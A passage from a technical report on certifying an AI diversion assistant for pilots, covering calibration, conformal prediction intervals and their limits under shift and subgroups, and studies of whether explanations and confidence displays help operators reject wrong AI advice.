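| 60% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 10 points |
| 80% | 300 | 225 | 75% | 5 points |
| 95% | 600 | 564 | 94% | 1 point |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of landings in each row:

0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.1 percentage points.

This average is much smaller than the gap in the top row, where the assistant is most overconfident. Engineers also have to sort a real system's many different probabilities into bins, and opposite errors can cancel within a bin. If half of the landings in a bin have a stated probability of 92 per cent and an actual rate of 98, and the other half have the reverse, the bin shows no gap.

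A company can also use this table to choose the level it specifies under EXP-07. If the assistant withholds every prediction with a stated probability below 90 per cent, it presents 600 predictions, and the aircraft overruns in 36 of those cases. It also withholds 275 predictions for landings in which the aircraft would have stopped in time.

Even perfectly calibrated confidence can be useless for a single landing. Suppose 900 of 1,000 landings are on long runways, where every aircraft stops in time, and 100 are on short runways, where only 70 do. An assistant that ignores its inputs and always states 97 per cent confidence that the aircraft will stop in time is perfectly calibrated, because 970 of the 1,000 do. But a pilot approaching a short runway would see 97 per cent when the true figure is 70. An assistant that stated 100 per cent for long runways and 70 per cent for short ones would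 also be perfectly calibrated, and far more useful. A standard that requires calibration therefore also needs to require that the stated figures separate safe landings from unsafe ones.

### An interval built from past errors

Split conformal prediction produces an interval without relying on the model's own estimate of its confidence. For the landing-distance model, the procedure that Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe would go as follows:

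1. Train the model on one set of landings and keep 999 others for calibration.
2. Compute the absolute error of the prediction for each of the 999.
3. Sort the errors and take the 950th smallest. Suppose it is 180 metres.
4. For each new landing, give the prediction plus or minus 180 metres.

Suppose a third airport, C, has a 2,100-metre runway, and the model predicts a landing distance of 1,850 metres. The interval runs from 1,670 to 2,030 metres, so its upper end is 70 metres short of the runway's end.

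The reason for taking the 950th error lies in a short proof, which *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) sets out. Add tonight's error, which nobody knows yet, to the 999 known ones. If tonight's landing is no different in kind from the others, its error is equally likely to be the smallest of the 1,000, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. It has a 950 in 1,000 chance of being among the 950 smallest, and in that case it is no larger than 180 metres. In general, with *n* calibration cases and a target of 1 − *α*, engineers take the *k*-th smallest error, where

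*k* = (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up.

The interval then contains the true value with a probability of at least *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − *α*.

The proof assumes that the cases are exchangeable, which *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) defines to mean that reordering the cases does not change their joint probability distribution. Landings drawn independently from the same unchanging conditions meet this assumption. The method needs no assumption about how good the model is, because a poor model produces large calibration errors and therefore a wide interval.

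A finite interval needs enough calibration data. With 18 calibration landings, a 95 per cent target requires the 19th smallest error, which does not exist, so the interval is infinite. A 99.9 per cent target requires at least 999 landings, and with exactly 999 the interval depends entirely on the largest error.

The 95 per cent is an average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn and all the landings that might follow. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026), which concerns radiotherapy planning, likewise describes the guarantee as holding "marginally over the calibration and test data". With the company's own 999 calibration landings, the true coverage may be a little higher or lower. If the landings are independent, coverage varies between calibration sets of this size with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, and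 about 8 per cent of sets would give coverage below 94 per cent. With 99 landings, the standard deviation would be 2.2 points. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a company can get a firmer guarantee for its own set by aiming slightly above 95 per cent.

The interval does not show how large the remaining errors are. The 49 largest calibration errors could be around 190 metres or around 900, and the assistant would display the same 2,030 metres. The guarantee also does not limit how many misses are in the dangerous direction, since all 5 per cent could be landings that run longer than the upper end. If the pilot only needs an upper limit, engineers should sort the signed errors (actual distance minus predicted distance) and add the 950th smallest to the prediction. The 95 per cent guarantee then applies to the upper limit itself.

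An interval that is always plus or minus 180 metres also makes the monitoring in EXP-07 pointless, because its width never changes. Engineers can fix this by dividing each calibration error by an estimate of how uncertain that prediction was, such as the spread between several models. If the 950th smallest ratio is 2, a landing with a spread of 60 metres gets an interval of plus or minus 120 metres, and one with a spread of 150 metres gets plus or minus 300 metres. The overall guarantee is the same, but the monitor can identify landings with uncertain predictions.

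### When the misses fall on one group

Suppose the manufacturer has extended the operational design domain to icy runways, which account for 5 per cent of landings. The intervals could contain the true distance in only 60 per cent of icy landings and about 96.8 per cent of the others, because

0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 96.8 ≈ 95 per cent.

The company would have met its target even though the interval failed in two out of five landings on ice. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a starker example from medicine, in which a doctor's predictions are right for 95 per cent of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

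One remedy is to sort the errors separately for each runway condition. About 50 of the 999 calibration landings would be on ice, and the formula uses the 49th smallest of their errors. If that is 420 metres, the interval for an icy runway at C extends to 2,270 metres, beyond the 2,100 available. A pilot who saw only the overall interval would have expected the aircraft to stop with 70 metres to spare.

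Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this method gives the required coverage within each group. But the interval for icy landings now depends on the second-largest error in just 50 landings. If the engineers also divided the icy landings into five bands of weight, each band would have about 10 landings and its interval would be infinite.

The company could try to protect every possible group above a certain size without naming any of them. Barber and colleagues consider groups that make up at least 10 per cent of the population. If the intervals fail in 0.5 per cent of all cases, the failure rate in any such group is at most 5 per cent, even if every failure falls in that group. To protect a group as small as the icy landings, the overall failure rate has to be 0.25 per cent. The interval for every landing, on a dry or icy runway, would then depend on the 998th smallest of the 999 errors.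 Barber and colleagues prove that no method that gives this protection for every distribution can produce substantially shorter intervals on average. The company therefore has to choose which groups to protect, and the authority should review that choice as a safety decision.

### Why no method can cover every individual case

A pilot would like a 95 per cent guarantee for tonight's exact weight, wind and temperature, but no useful method can provide one without assumptions about how landings behave.

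The calibration data almost certainly contain no landing at exactly 61.37 tonnes with a tailwind of 6.2 knots. They are therefore compatible with a world in which the aircraft needs about 1,850 metres in those conditions, and with one in which it needs 5,000 metres at that exact combination and behaves normally everywhere else. A method that guarantees 95 per cent coverage in every possible world must allow for 5,000 metres and, by the same argument, any other distance. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when inputs vary continuously, such a method must return an infinitely long interval at least 95 per cent of the time. This is true even if the real landings contain no such anomalies, because the guarantee must also hold in worlds where they do.

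The proof applies only if engineers make no assumptions, and in aviation they can make good ones. For example, ten extra kilograms will not add three kilometres to a landing. If engineers assume that landing distance varies smoothly with weight, they can use landings at 61 and 62 tonnes as evidence about one at 61.37 tonnes. But they then have to defend the assumption, which may fail where the physics changes abruptly, such as at the speed where a tyre starts to ride on a film of water.

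More recent work looks for guarantees between the overall average and the individual case. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) notes that similar impossibility results apply to estimates of an average or median for given inputs. The paper seeks to control coverage in an *Lᵏ* sense. Measures of this kind raise the failure rate for each sort of case to the power *k*, average the results and take the *k*-th root, so concentrated failures count for more. With *k* = 2, the icy-runway example gives 9.5 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if the failures were spread evenly. A certifier could use such a figure to spot uneven coverage, but a pilot about to land on ice still needs the interval for icy runways.

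### What shift does to the guarantee

The guarantee no longer holds once future landings differ from those in the calibration set. If the airline moves its aircraft north and the share of icy landings rises from 5 to 20 per cent, coverage with the single 180-metre interval falls to about 89 per cent, although neither the model nor the aircraft has changed. Separate intervals for each runway condition would still have 95 per cent coverage, because a change in the mix does not affect coverage within each condition. When engineers know how the mix has changed, they can also weight the calibration errors to match it. Here they would count each icy landing four times as heavily and every other landing slightly less.

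Neither remedy works if the relation between the inputs and the landing distance changes. Suppose a new type of tyre adds 100 metres to every icy landing. The weight, wind, temperature and runway condition look the same as before, so a monitor that checks inputs against the operational design domain will not detect the change. The engineers will find out only by comparing predictions with measured distances from new landings.

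The anti-icing fault described earlier is an extreme case. Once crews land with the switch on, the predictions are 400 metres too short, and an interval of plus or minus 180 metres would miss the true distance on nearly every landing.

Landings can also depend on one another. Aircraft that arrive during the same storm may all need more runway than predicted, so 100 such landings contain less information than 100 from different nights. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) shows that coverage for dependent data is at least 1 − *α* minus three penalties, two for the calibration data and one for the new case. If these add up to 3 percentage points, a nominal 95 per cent guarantee falls to 92 per cent. The company has to justify the penalties with assumptions about how strongly the landings depend on one another.

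The assistant's own recommendations can break exchangeability too. Imagine ten airports with equally long runways, at which the aircraft would need the same true distance. At each airport, the actual distance exceeds the upper end of the interval in 2.5 per cent of cases. If the assistant recommends the airport with the shortest predicted distance, it picks the one where the model has underestimated the most. If the errors are independent, the chance that the aircraft needs more than the stated upper limit is

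1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22 per cent.

An interval that was valid for a randomly chosen airport is far too optimistic for the recommended one. The effect would usually be smaller in practice, because real airports differ more than those in the example and their errors are partly shared. Angelopoulos and colleagues discuss the general problem as "selective coverage". A company could check for it by measuring coverage only on flights where the aircraft landed at the recommended airport.

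### How certain the reasons are

An explanation can be uncertain even when the prediction is exact. In the earlier SHAP example, the 328 metres attributed to the wet surface was the average of 306 and 350, one figure for each order of the inputs. Software can calculate both orders when there are two inputs, but with dozens it usually samples orders at random, so two runs for the same flight can give different figures. In the two-input example, an average of ten random orders would have a standard error of about 7 metres, so the display might show 321 metres on one run and 335 on the next.

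Programmers can make the figure repeatable by starting the random-number generator from the same point each time, but this only hides the sampling error. More samples reduce that error, but even "328 ± 2 metres" would be the wrong answer for a pilot who wants to know how much difference a dry runway would make, which is 350 metres.

A company that needs a fast approximation could calibrate it the same way as the predictions. Engineers would compute the exact Shapley values for 999 recorded flights, compare them with the fast estimates, and take the 950th smallest difference. This is easier than calibrating landing distances because a computer can calculate the correct answer without a flight. The guarantee would have the same limits, including its dependence on future flights resembling the recorded ones.

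Reasons can also vary between models that predict equally well. Heavier aircraft approach faster, so the data may not determine how much of the extra distance to attribute to weight and how much to speed. Two models trained on the same landings from different random starting points might both predict an extra 240 metres, but one might attribute 200 to weight and 40 to speed, and the other 60 to weight and 180 to speed. If the first model is the one in the aircraft, "Weight adds 200 metres" can be a faithful explanation of its output. Engineers should still treat the disagreement as a warning that the data do not support this as a claim about the aircraft, and that the model may predict the wrong distance when a heavy aircraft approaches slowly.

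Uncertain inputs can also change the reason for a recommendation. If the reported tailwind may be off by 3 knots, the assistant can repeat the calculation across that range. If the result stays the same, the assistant can state, "B remains the recommendation for any tailwind up to 8 knots." If the result changes, the pilot needs to know that the choice depends on a wind report that may be wrong.

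The statement "If the runway at A were dry, the predicted distance would be 350 metres shorter" has no sampling error, because the assistant gets the figure by running the model once more. Conformal prediction cannot establish from ordinary records whether the real aircraft would stop 350 metres sooner. It requires past cases in which somebody measured the true value, but each recorded landing took place on either a wet runway or a dry one, so the difference was never measured. To estimate the error in the 350 metres for the real aircraft, the manufacturer would need paired test landings, with the same aircraft at the same weight on the same runway, before and after wetting it.

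## Whether explanations help operators judge correctly

A pilot may accept a bad recommendation even when the explanation is true, well timed and accompanied by a calibrated confidence figure. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to give people both right and wrong advice and record how they respond to each.

### Telling right advice from wrong

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines appropriate reliance as accepting correct advice or correcting incorrect advice. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice.

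Suppose a company tests two displays for the diversion assistant on 1,000 simulated flights each. The recommendation is right on 900 flights and wrong on 100. There are only two airports, so a pilot who rejects a wrong recommendation ends up at the right one.

| | Recommendation right (900 flights) | Recommendation wrong (100 flights) |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot accepts | Correct acceptance: 891 with display 1, 855 with display 2 | Over-reliance: 90 with display 1, 54 with display 2 |
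| Pilot rejects | Under-reliance: 9 with display 1, 45 with display 2 | Correct rejection: 10 with display 1, 46 with display 2 |

Pilots choose the right airport on 901 flights with either display. With display 1 they follow 90 of the 100 wrong recommendations, and with display 2 they follow only 54. But display 2 also leads them to reject 36 more good recommendations, so the difference doesn't show up in average accuracy.

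The average also depends on how many wrong recommendations the company puts into the trial. If half had been wrong and the pilots had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been 54.5 per cent with display 1 and 70.5 per cent with display 2. A trial should therefore report acceptance separately for right and wrong recommendations. With display 1, pilots accepted 99 per cent of the right recommendations and 90 per cent of the wrong ones. With display 2, they accepted 95 per cent and 54 per cent. An explanation helps pilots judge if it widens the gap between the two rates, but only makes them more compliant if it raises both equally.

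Ratings of trust and satisfaction are even less informative, because pilots who almost never disagree with display 1 may well say they trust it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated one kind of heat map as easy to understand and trustworthy. Such ratings cannot show whether the clinicians would have noticed a wrong diagnosis.

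Operators can prefer explanations that are not the ones that help them most. Koo and colleagues (2015) put drivers in a simulator with automatic braking and gave them spoken messages just before the car acted. Drivers preferred messages that gave only the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead". They drove most safely when the message gave both the action and the reason, but that version also produced more negative feelings.

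### What people do with an explanation

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked 1,626 crowd workers, who are paid to do short online tasks, either to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or to answer logic questions from a law-school entrance test. Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. In many earlier experiments, the AI had been much more accurate than the participants, so they could improve their scores by always agreeing with it.

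On the beer reviews, unaided participants were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. Participants who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 per cent. Also highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI did not change their accuracy significantly (88 per cent). On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Explanations written by a person did not significantly raise accuracy either.

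The exception was the book reviews, where highlighting improved accuracy by 5 per cent on the cases the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those errors themselves and learned to rely on the AI less.

This pattern largely holds for language models too. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or the answer came with sources, both of which gave them something to check.

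Professional training doesn't remove the problem. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They saw two cases without AI predictions and six with them. For three of the six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heat map over the chest X-ray.

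| | Change in accuracy without explanation | Change in accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73.0 per cent. With the biased model, the explanation recovered about 2.3 points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The explanation may therefore have helped modestly, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not have made up for the accuracy lost with the biased model.

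The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The heat maps explaining its output contained a clue to this bias, because they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. To use that clue, a clinician had to notice the highlighted bone, recognise it as a sign of age and infer that the model was using age to diagnose pneumonia. A written statement that the model rates pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over would have told clinicians this directly.

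Other medical studies have mostly measured average accuracy. In one study, which the imaging review rates among the most reliable, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5 per cent accurate alone and 87.7 per cent accurate with the AI's prediction. Adding a saliency map raised accuracy to 88.5 per cent, but this further gain was not significant.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports more encouraging results from a newer experiment, in which 101 radiologists made 2,020 assessments with GPT-4's help. GPT-4 gave them a diagnosis alone, a list of the five most likely diagnoses, or a diagnosis with its reasoning. Those who read the reasoning were the most accurate on average, but this does not show whether the reasoning helped them catch GPT-4's errors or led more of them to accept its correct answers.

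*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* measures this more directly, by counting the submitted diagnoses that agree with a wrong suggestion the physician could see. Qazi and colleagues (2025) also planted errors. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 20 hours of training in using AI, then six cases to diagnose with a language model's advice. Doctors who received wrong advice in three of the cases scored 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for those who received only sound advice.

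### Two meta-analyses that seem to disagree

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference.

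Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search the literature and extract the data. From 1,955 results in 420 papers, they found a gain of 0.53 over people alone. This time the gain was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation.

The new result is weaker evidence for explanations than it looks. The analysis is exploratory, and experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. More importantly, it measures how much people improve on their own performance when they use AI. If a doctor is right in 70 per cent of cases and the AI in 90 per cent, a doctor who accepts every AI answer gains 20 points without judging whether any of them is correct. An explanation that only made doctors more likely to accept the AI's answers would increase that gain. Comparing the combination with the better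 of the person and the AI would be more informative, but only 171 of the 1,955 results allow this. On that measure, the combination scored 0.35 lower, and the paper reports no link between explanations and performance.

### When checking becomes easy

Vasconcelos and colleagues designed a task in which an explanation could make a wrong answer obvious. Across five studies, 731 online participants tried to identify which of four exits from a maze was correct. An AI suggested an exit and was wrong one time in five. The explanation highlighted the AI's route through the maze, which passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

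Highlighting the route reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no notable difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Solving a large maze alone takes much more effort than following a coloured line and looking for a wall. A written list of turns ("left, up, right") contains the same route but is harder to check, and the follow-up studies found larger reductions in over-reliance when the explanation took less effort to use. People also relied on wrong answers less when they could earn more for being right.

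Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the cost of checking against its benefit. In the earlier notation, *e* is the chance that a recommendation is wrong and *W* the loss from following a wrong one. If *d* is the chance that a check reveals the error and *c* is the cost of the check in time and effort, checking pays when

*e × d × W > c.*

An explanation can help by making a recommendation easier to check or by helping operators catch more errors when they check. A long explanation of a simple decision does neither, because reading it takes as much effort as working out the answer. Operators will probably also check less as a model improves, because each check is less likely to find an error. If checks catch 80 per cent of errors, one check in 125 finds an error when 1 recommendation in 100 is wrong, and one in 1,250 does when 1 in 1,000 is wrong.

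### Air traffic controllers

Some of the closest evidence for aviation comes from an experiment with air traffic controllers in the European MAHALO project, which Westin, Borst and colleagues report in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. Thirty-four controllers in Italy and Sweden took part, and the researchers analysed data from 32. In each of 18 simulated runs, two aircraft were on course to come too close, and an AI agent advised a change of heading for one of them.

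The researchers varied how closely the advice matched the controller's own way of solving conflicts, and how much the display explained. At the lowest level, the display showed a line for the advised heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict, and the highest level added text giving the system's target separation.

More explanation had no significant overall effect on any of the seven measures, which included acceptance, understanding, workload and response time. Any trends favored less explanation, and in some cases controllers accepted and agreed with the advice most when they saw the least explanation.

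This could mean that the explanations worked. In one scenario at the highest level, controllers whose usual safety margin was close to the system's left the planned separation unchanged, while those who preferred a different margin altered it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles. Controllers could read in the text what separation to expect, and they corrected it if they disagreed. Westin and colleagues note that transparency should reduce acceptance of advice that does not suit the situation.

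The experiment cannot show whether explanations help controllers judge advice correctly, because it had no condition in which the advice was plainly wrong. It found no extra workload, but this is only mildly reassuring because the sample was small, an automated agent handled the routine traffic, and the simulator paused while controllers rated each piece of advice.

*Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, describes simulations with Spanish controllers in a second European project, TAPAS. The study relied on observation, questionnaires and discussions afterwards. Controllers resolving conflicts had little time for explanations. They wanted to see the aircraft involved, the time left, the expected separation and one recommended solution, with others available if they looked for them. They also found it very useful to have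 this information on the radar screen, since looking at a second screen took their eyes off the traffic. Staff who planned traffic flows a day ahead had more time, but they too said the tool gave more detail than they would use in operation, and thought it would be more useful in training and certification.

In some runs, the TAPAS researchers made the system malfunction while it was resolving conflicts by itself. The controllers noticed and took over every time. Valle and colleagues expected this of well-trained staff, but the controllers worried that years of monitoring would erode their ability to do so. These results also do not show that someone would catch a plausible recommendation based on a wrong runway report.

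### Pilots, drivers and plant operators

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) used a flight simulator to test how accurate and inaccurate advice affects pilots. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. One group had no decision aid, the second had a display that described the icing, and the third had a display that told them what to do. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When the displays were wrong, pilots using them did worse than those with no aid, and performance fell further with the display that gave commands.

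A description leaves the pilot to work out the response, so a pilot who notices that the description does not match the aircraft's behaviour has a chance to stop before acting on it. This is a reason to show the margins and runway conditions at both airports at least as prominently as the recommendation "Divert to B".

An early recommendation can also narrow the search for alternatives. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied 30 airline pilots using software to replan a flight around bad weather. Some versions proposed a complete route, while others left more of the planning to the pilot. The version pilots used strongly influenced which options they explored, and a poor proposed route could sway them even though they had the information to find a better one.

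Mosier and colleagues (1998) found that pilots in a simulator shut down a healthy engine after a false fire message, and many later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared. This is automation bias, the use of an automated cue instead of searching for information oneself. A display that lists reasons for following a recommendation cannot help a pilot who has stopped looking for evidence against it.

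In nuclear power, Skraaning and Jamieson (2021) tested transparent displays with licensed crews in full-scale plant simulators. The displays improved performance when they showed what individual automatic controllers and protections were doing, but the researchers found no such benefit when automation carried out whole procedures and a separate display described its activity. A crew can check the state of one valve against other instruments more easily than it can check an account of a whole procedure.

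Time pressure makes it harder for explanations to help operators. Luckcuck and colleagues warn that even outside emergencies, too much detail could delay an operator's own decision at a critical moment. Swaroop and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles with and without time pressure, and found that the pressure changed which kinds of AI assistance were most useful. A company therefore cannot assume that the display that works best in an unhurried comparison will also work best when a pilot has a minute to decide.

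### Showing confidence

The best evidence for confidence displays also comes from pilots. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a neural-network aid for icing with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half of them knew only the aid's overall reliability, so they could not use it to tell which advice to doubt. The other half saw the aid's current confidence, which changed from case to case. The second group had significantly fewer stalls and was more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

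Helldin and colleagues (2013) found a similar result with 59 drivers and a simulated self-driving car in snow. Drivers with a display showing how uncertain it was that the car could continue driving itself took over faster when they had to. They also trusted the car less, so a company that measured success by trust would have rejected the better display.

Knowing that a prediction is doubtful does not tell an operator what the right answer is. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that confidence scores helped lay participants decide when to trust a model, but did not make their decisions more accurate. Bansal and colleagues found the same when they tested a kind of low-confidence warning. Their display always explained the AI's answer, and when the AI's confidence was below about 89 per cent, it also gave reasons for the next most likely answer. In each set of 50 reviews, the 25 below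 this threshold contained 7 of the AI's 8 errors. Participants agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, because they still had to find the right answer themselves. Like the slush warning, a low-confidence warning therefore has to include a fall-back.

Words convey probability less accurately than numbers do. Budescu and colleagues (2009) asked people to interpret sentences from climate reports in which "very unlikely" officially means a probability below 10 per cent. Many readers thought the phrase meant a much higher probability, even when they could look up the definition. In later work, printing the number beside the phrase brought readers' estimates closer to the intended meaning. Pilots could learn a fixed vocabulary in training, but adding the number takes little extra space, as in "low confidence (60%)".

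The way a system words its uncertainty can change how people use its answers. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered medical questions with the help of a simulated AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and their own answers were more often correct, although some over-reliance remained. Such phrases, like percentages, need to be calibrated to how likely the answer is to be correct.

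Intervals show the size of a possible error, but people can misread them. Savelli and Joslyn (2013) found that some readers mistook the ends of a temperature forecast's interval for the daytime high and the night-time low. Similarly, a pilot who saw "1,670 to 2,030 m" could take the lower figure as the distance with hard braking and the upper as the distance with gentle braking. The wording "could need up to 2,030 m" is harder to misread.

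A classifier can give a set of possible answers, much as a model that predicts a number can give an interval. Dongping Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave people sets built by conformal prediction to help them label photographs. On easy images, the sets helped no more than the model's single best guess, and sometimes less. They helped somewhat more on images unlike the training data, especially when the sets were small. A pilot would learn almost nothing from the set "dry, wet or icy", even if it always included the correct answer.

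Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs for reducing over-reliance on AI advice with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Participants had to click to see the advice, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing an explanation. But, as Vasconcelos and colleagues note, they also reduced reliance on correct advice, and people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

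Making the pilot choose an airport before seeing the recommendation might be worthwhile with an hour of fuel left, but not with smoke in the cabin. Explanations shown only on request cannot replace the information that must always be displayed, because a pilot who does not suspect a problem will not request an explanation.

### Why the results differ

The effort needed to check an explanation accounts well for the maze results and for why the controllers in TAPAS wanted so little explanation. It does not account for the heat-map results. Clinicians could look at a coloured patch in a second, but the patch did not lead most of them to the fault, so *c* and *d* were both low in the formula.

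Automation bias helps explain why people neglect evidence in front of them, but it cannot be the only cause, because the effect of an explanation varies so much. Similar participants can over-rely less on a wrong answer when the line on the screen goes through a wall. Higher pay also reduced over-reliance, which suggests that motivation matters. However, Mosier and colleagues found that telling pilots they were accountable had no significant effect on their errors, although pilots who already felt accountable checked more. A reminder on the display that "the pilot remains responsible" is therefore unlikely to reduce errors much.

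The content of the explanation seems to matter most. Fok and Weld (2023) argue that explanations rarely help a person and an AI together outperform either alone, because most explanations do not let people verify the AI's answer. A route drawn through a maze lets people verify it, and a source for a claim may too. Highlighted words in a review do not, because most reviews contain some words that support the wrong answer. By the same standard, "Assumes a dry runway, reported 14:05" is a better explanation than "Runway condition contributed most to this prediction".

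*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a simple test of whether people use what an explanation contains. The researchers showed clinicians an AI's recommended insulin dose with a false explanation, made by shuffling the patient's features and their contributions to the dose, and did not tell them about the shuffling. If clinicians accept a dose equally often with true and shuffled explanations, the explanations are not helping them judge it.

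### From volunteers to trained operators

Lay participants and clinicians both followed wrong advice that came with an explanation, and wrong advice also misled experienced pilots. Expertise alone may therefore not protect the crew. In several tasks, what people liked also differed from what helped them.

The size of an effect is much less likely to carry over. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid most participants 4 dollars for 20 minutes of solving mazes, and wrong answers had few consequences for them. Pilots have far more at stake, follow procedures that can require a check, and work with a colleague who may object. The 2026 meta-analysis found that crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did, whereas the 2024 one found no significant difference between types of participant. A company cannot use either result to convert a figure for crowd workers into one for pilots.

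An operator's knowledge may matter more than professional status. Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments that used the same interface for different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. When it was identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at the task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

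On a single flight, a pilot may be less accurate than the software on one question and better informed on another. The model probably predicts landing distance better than an unaided pilot would, so a pilot who overrides a prediction of 1,600 metres on instinct will often be wrong. But the pilot may have better information than the assistant about rain at B or a passenger's illness.

The biggest difference between these experiments and a working cockpit is the frequency of errors. The AI was wrong in 16 per cent of the beer reviews and 20 per cent of the mazes, so participants had good reason to stay alert. People are more likely to miss things that are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7 per cent of them when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did.

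If the assistant is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and a pilot receives 20 a year, that pilot will get a wrong one about once every 50 years. Most pilots would never see an error in service, so they could not learn from experience what one looks like. They would have to practise on errors planted in a simulator, where they would be expecting them.

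## How compliance is checked

When a safety assessment relies on pilots to catch the assistant's errors, the authority will want evidence from the company that they do. It can judge that evidence only against a requirement specific enough to test, with a claim, a measure, a threshold, a population of cases and a level of confidence. The examples below give these five parts for four requirements on the diversion assistant, using invented figures.

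| | Scope | Reason | Uncertainty | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant names any input outside the ODD and withdraws the prediction | The stated reason decided the recommendation | The aircraft stops within the displayed upper limit | Pilots read the page correctly |
| Measure | Share of cases with the right warning | Share of reasons that agree with the log and with a rerun | Share of landings within the limit | Share of pilots who report the margin, runway condition and deciding reason within 15 seconds |
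| Threshold | 99.9% | 99.9%, for right and for wrong recommendations | 95%, for each runway condition | 95% |
| Population | Simulated flights with an input outside its limits | Recorded flights, and flights with planted faults | New landings at recommended airports | Qualified pilots trained on the assistant |
| Confidence | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

A test can be worthless if it samples the wrong set of cases. Suppose the assistant gives a false reason once in 1,000 flights and recommends the wrong airport once in 1,000 flights. If both errors have the same cause, such as an out-of-date notice, every wrong recommendation could come with a false reason while the overall rate of false reasons still met the threshold. The company therefore has to test right and wrong recommendations separately. Wrong ones are rare in flight records, so testers have to introduce faults deliberately to get enough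 of them.

When testers check a stated reason by removing the fact it cites, the recommendation may stay the same even if the reason was true. Suppose the assistant recommends Airport B and states that it excluded Airport A because a notice listed the runway as closed. Testers delete the notice and run the assistant again. It now compares both airports and still recommends B, because B has the longer margin. The test should therefore check whether A returns to the comparison.

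Reviewers can check some claims without random sampling. For example, a rule that rejects landings above 70 tonnes is ordinary code, so they can read it and then test it at 69.9, 70.0 and 70.1 tonnes, and with the weight missing. Randomly selected flights would seldom include these cases.

### How many trials a claim needs

The rule that required about 3,000 error-free test cases of the model also applies to trials of explanations and displays. With 95 per cent confidence, *n* independent trials without a failure support a success rate of at least *R* if *R*ⁿ is at most 0.05. A rate of 95 per cent requires 59 trials, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048, and a rate of 99.9 per cent requires 2,995. The presentation requirement uses 95 per cent both for the share of pilots who must be able to read the page and for the confidence level of the test. If only 95 per cent of pilots could read the page,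 the chance that all 59 pilots in a test would succeed is less than one in 20.

A test that allows no failures needs fewer pilots but can easily reject a good design. Even if 99 per cent of pilots can read the page, a group of 59 will include at least one who can't 45 per cent of the time. With more pilots, the company can allow some failures and give a good design a better chance of passing.

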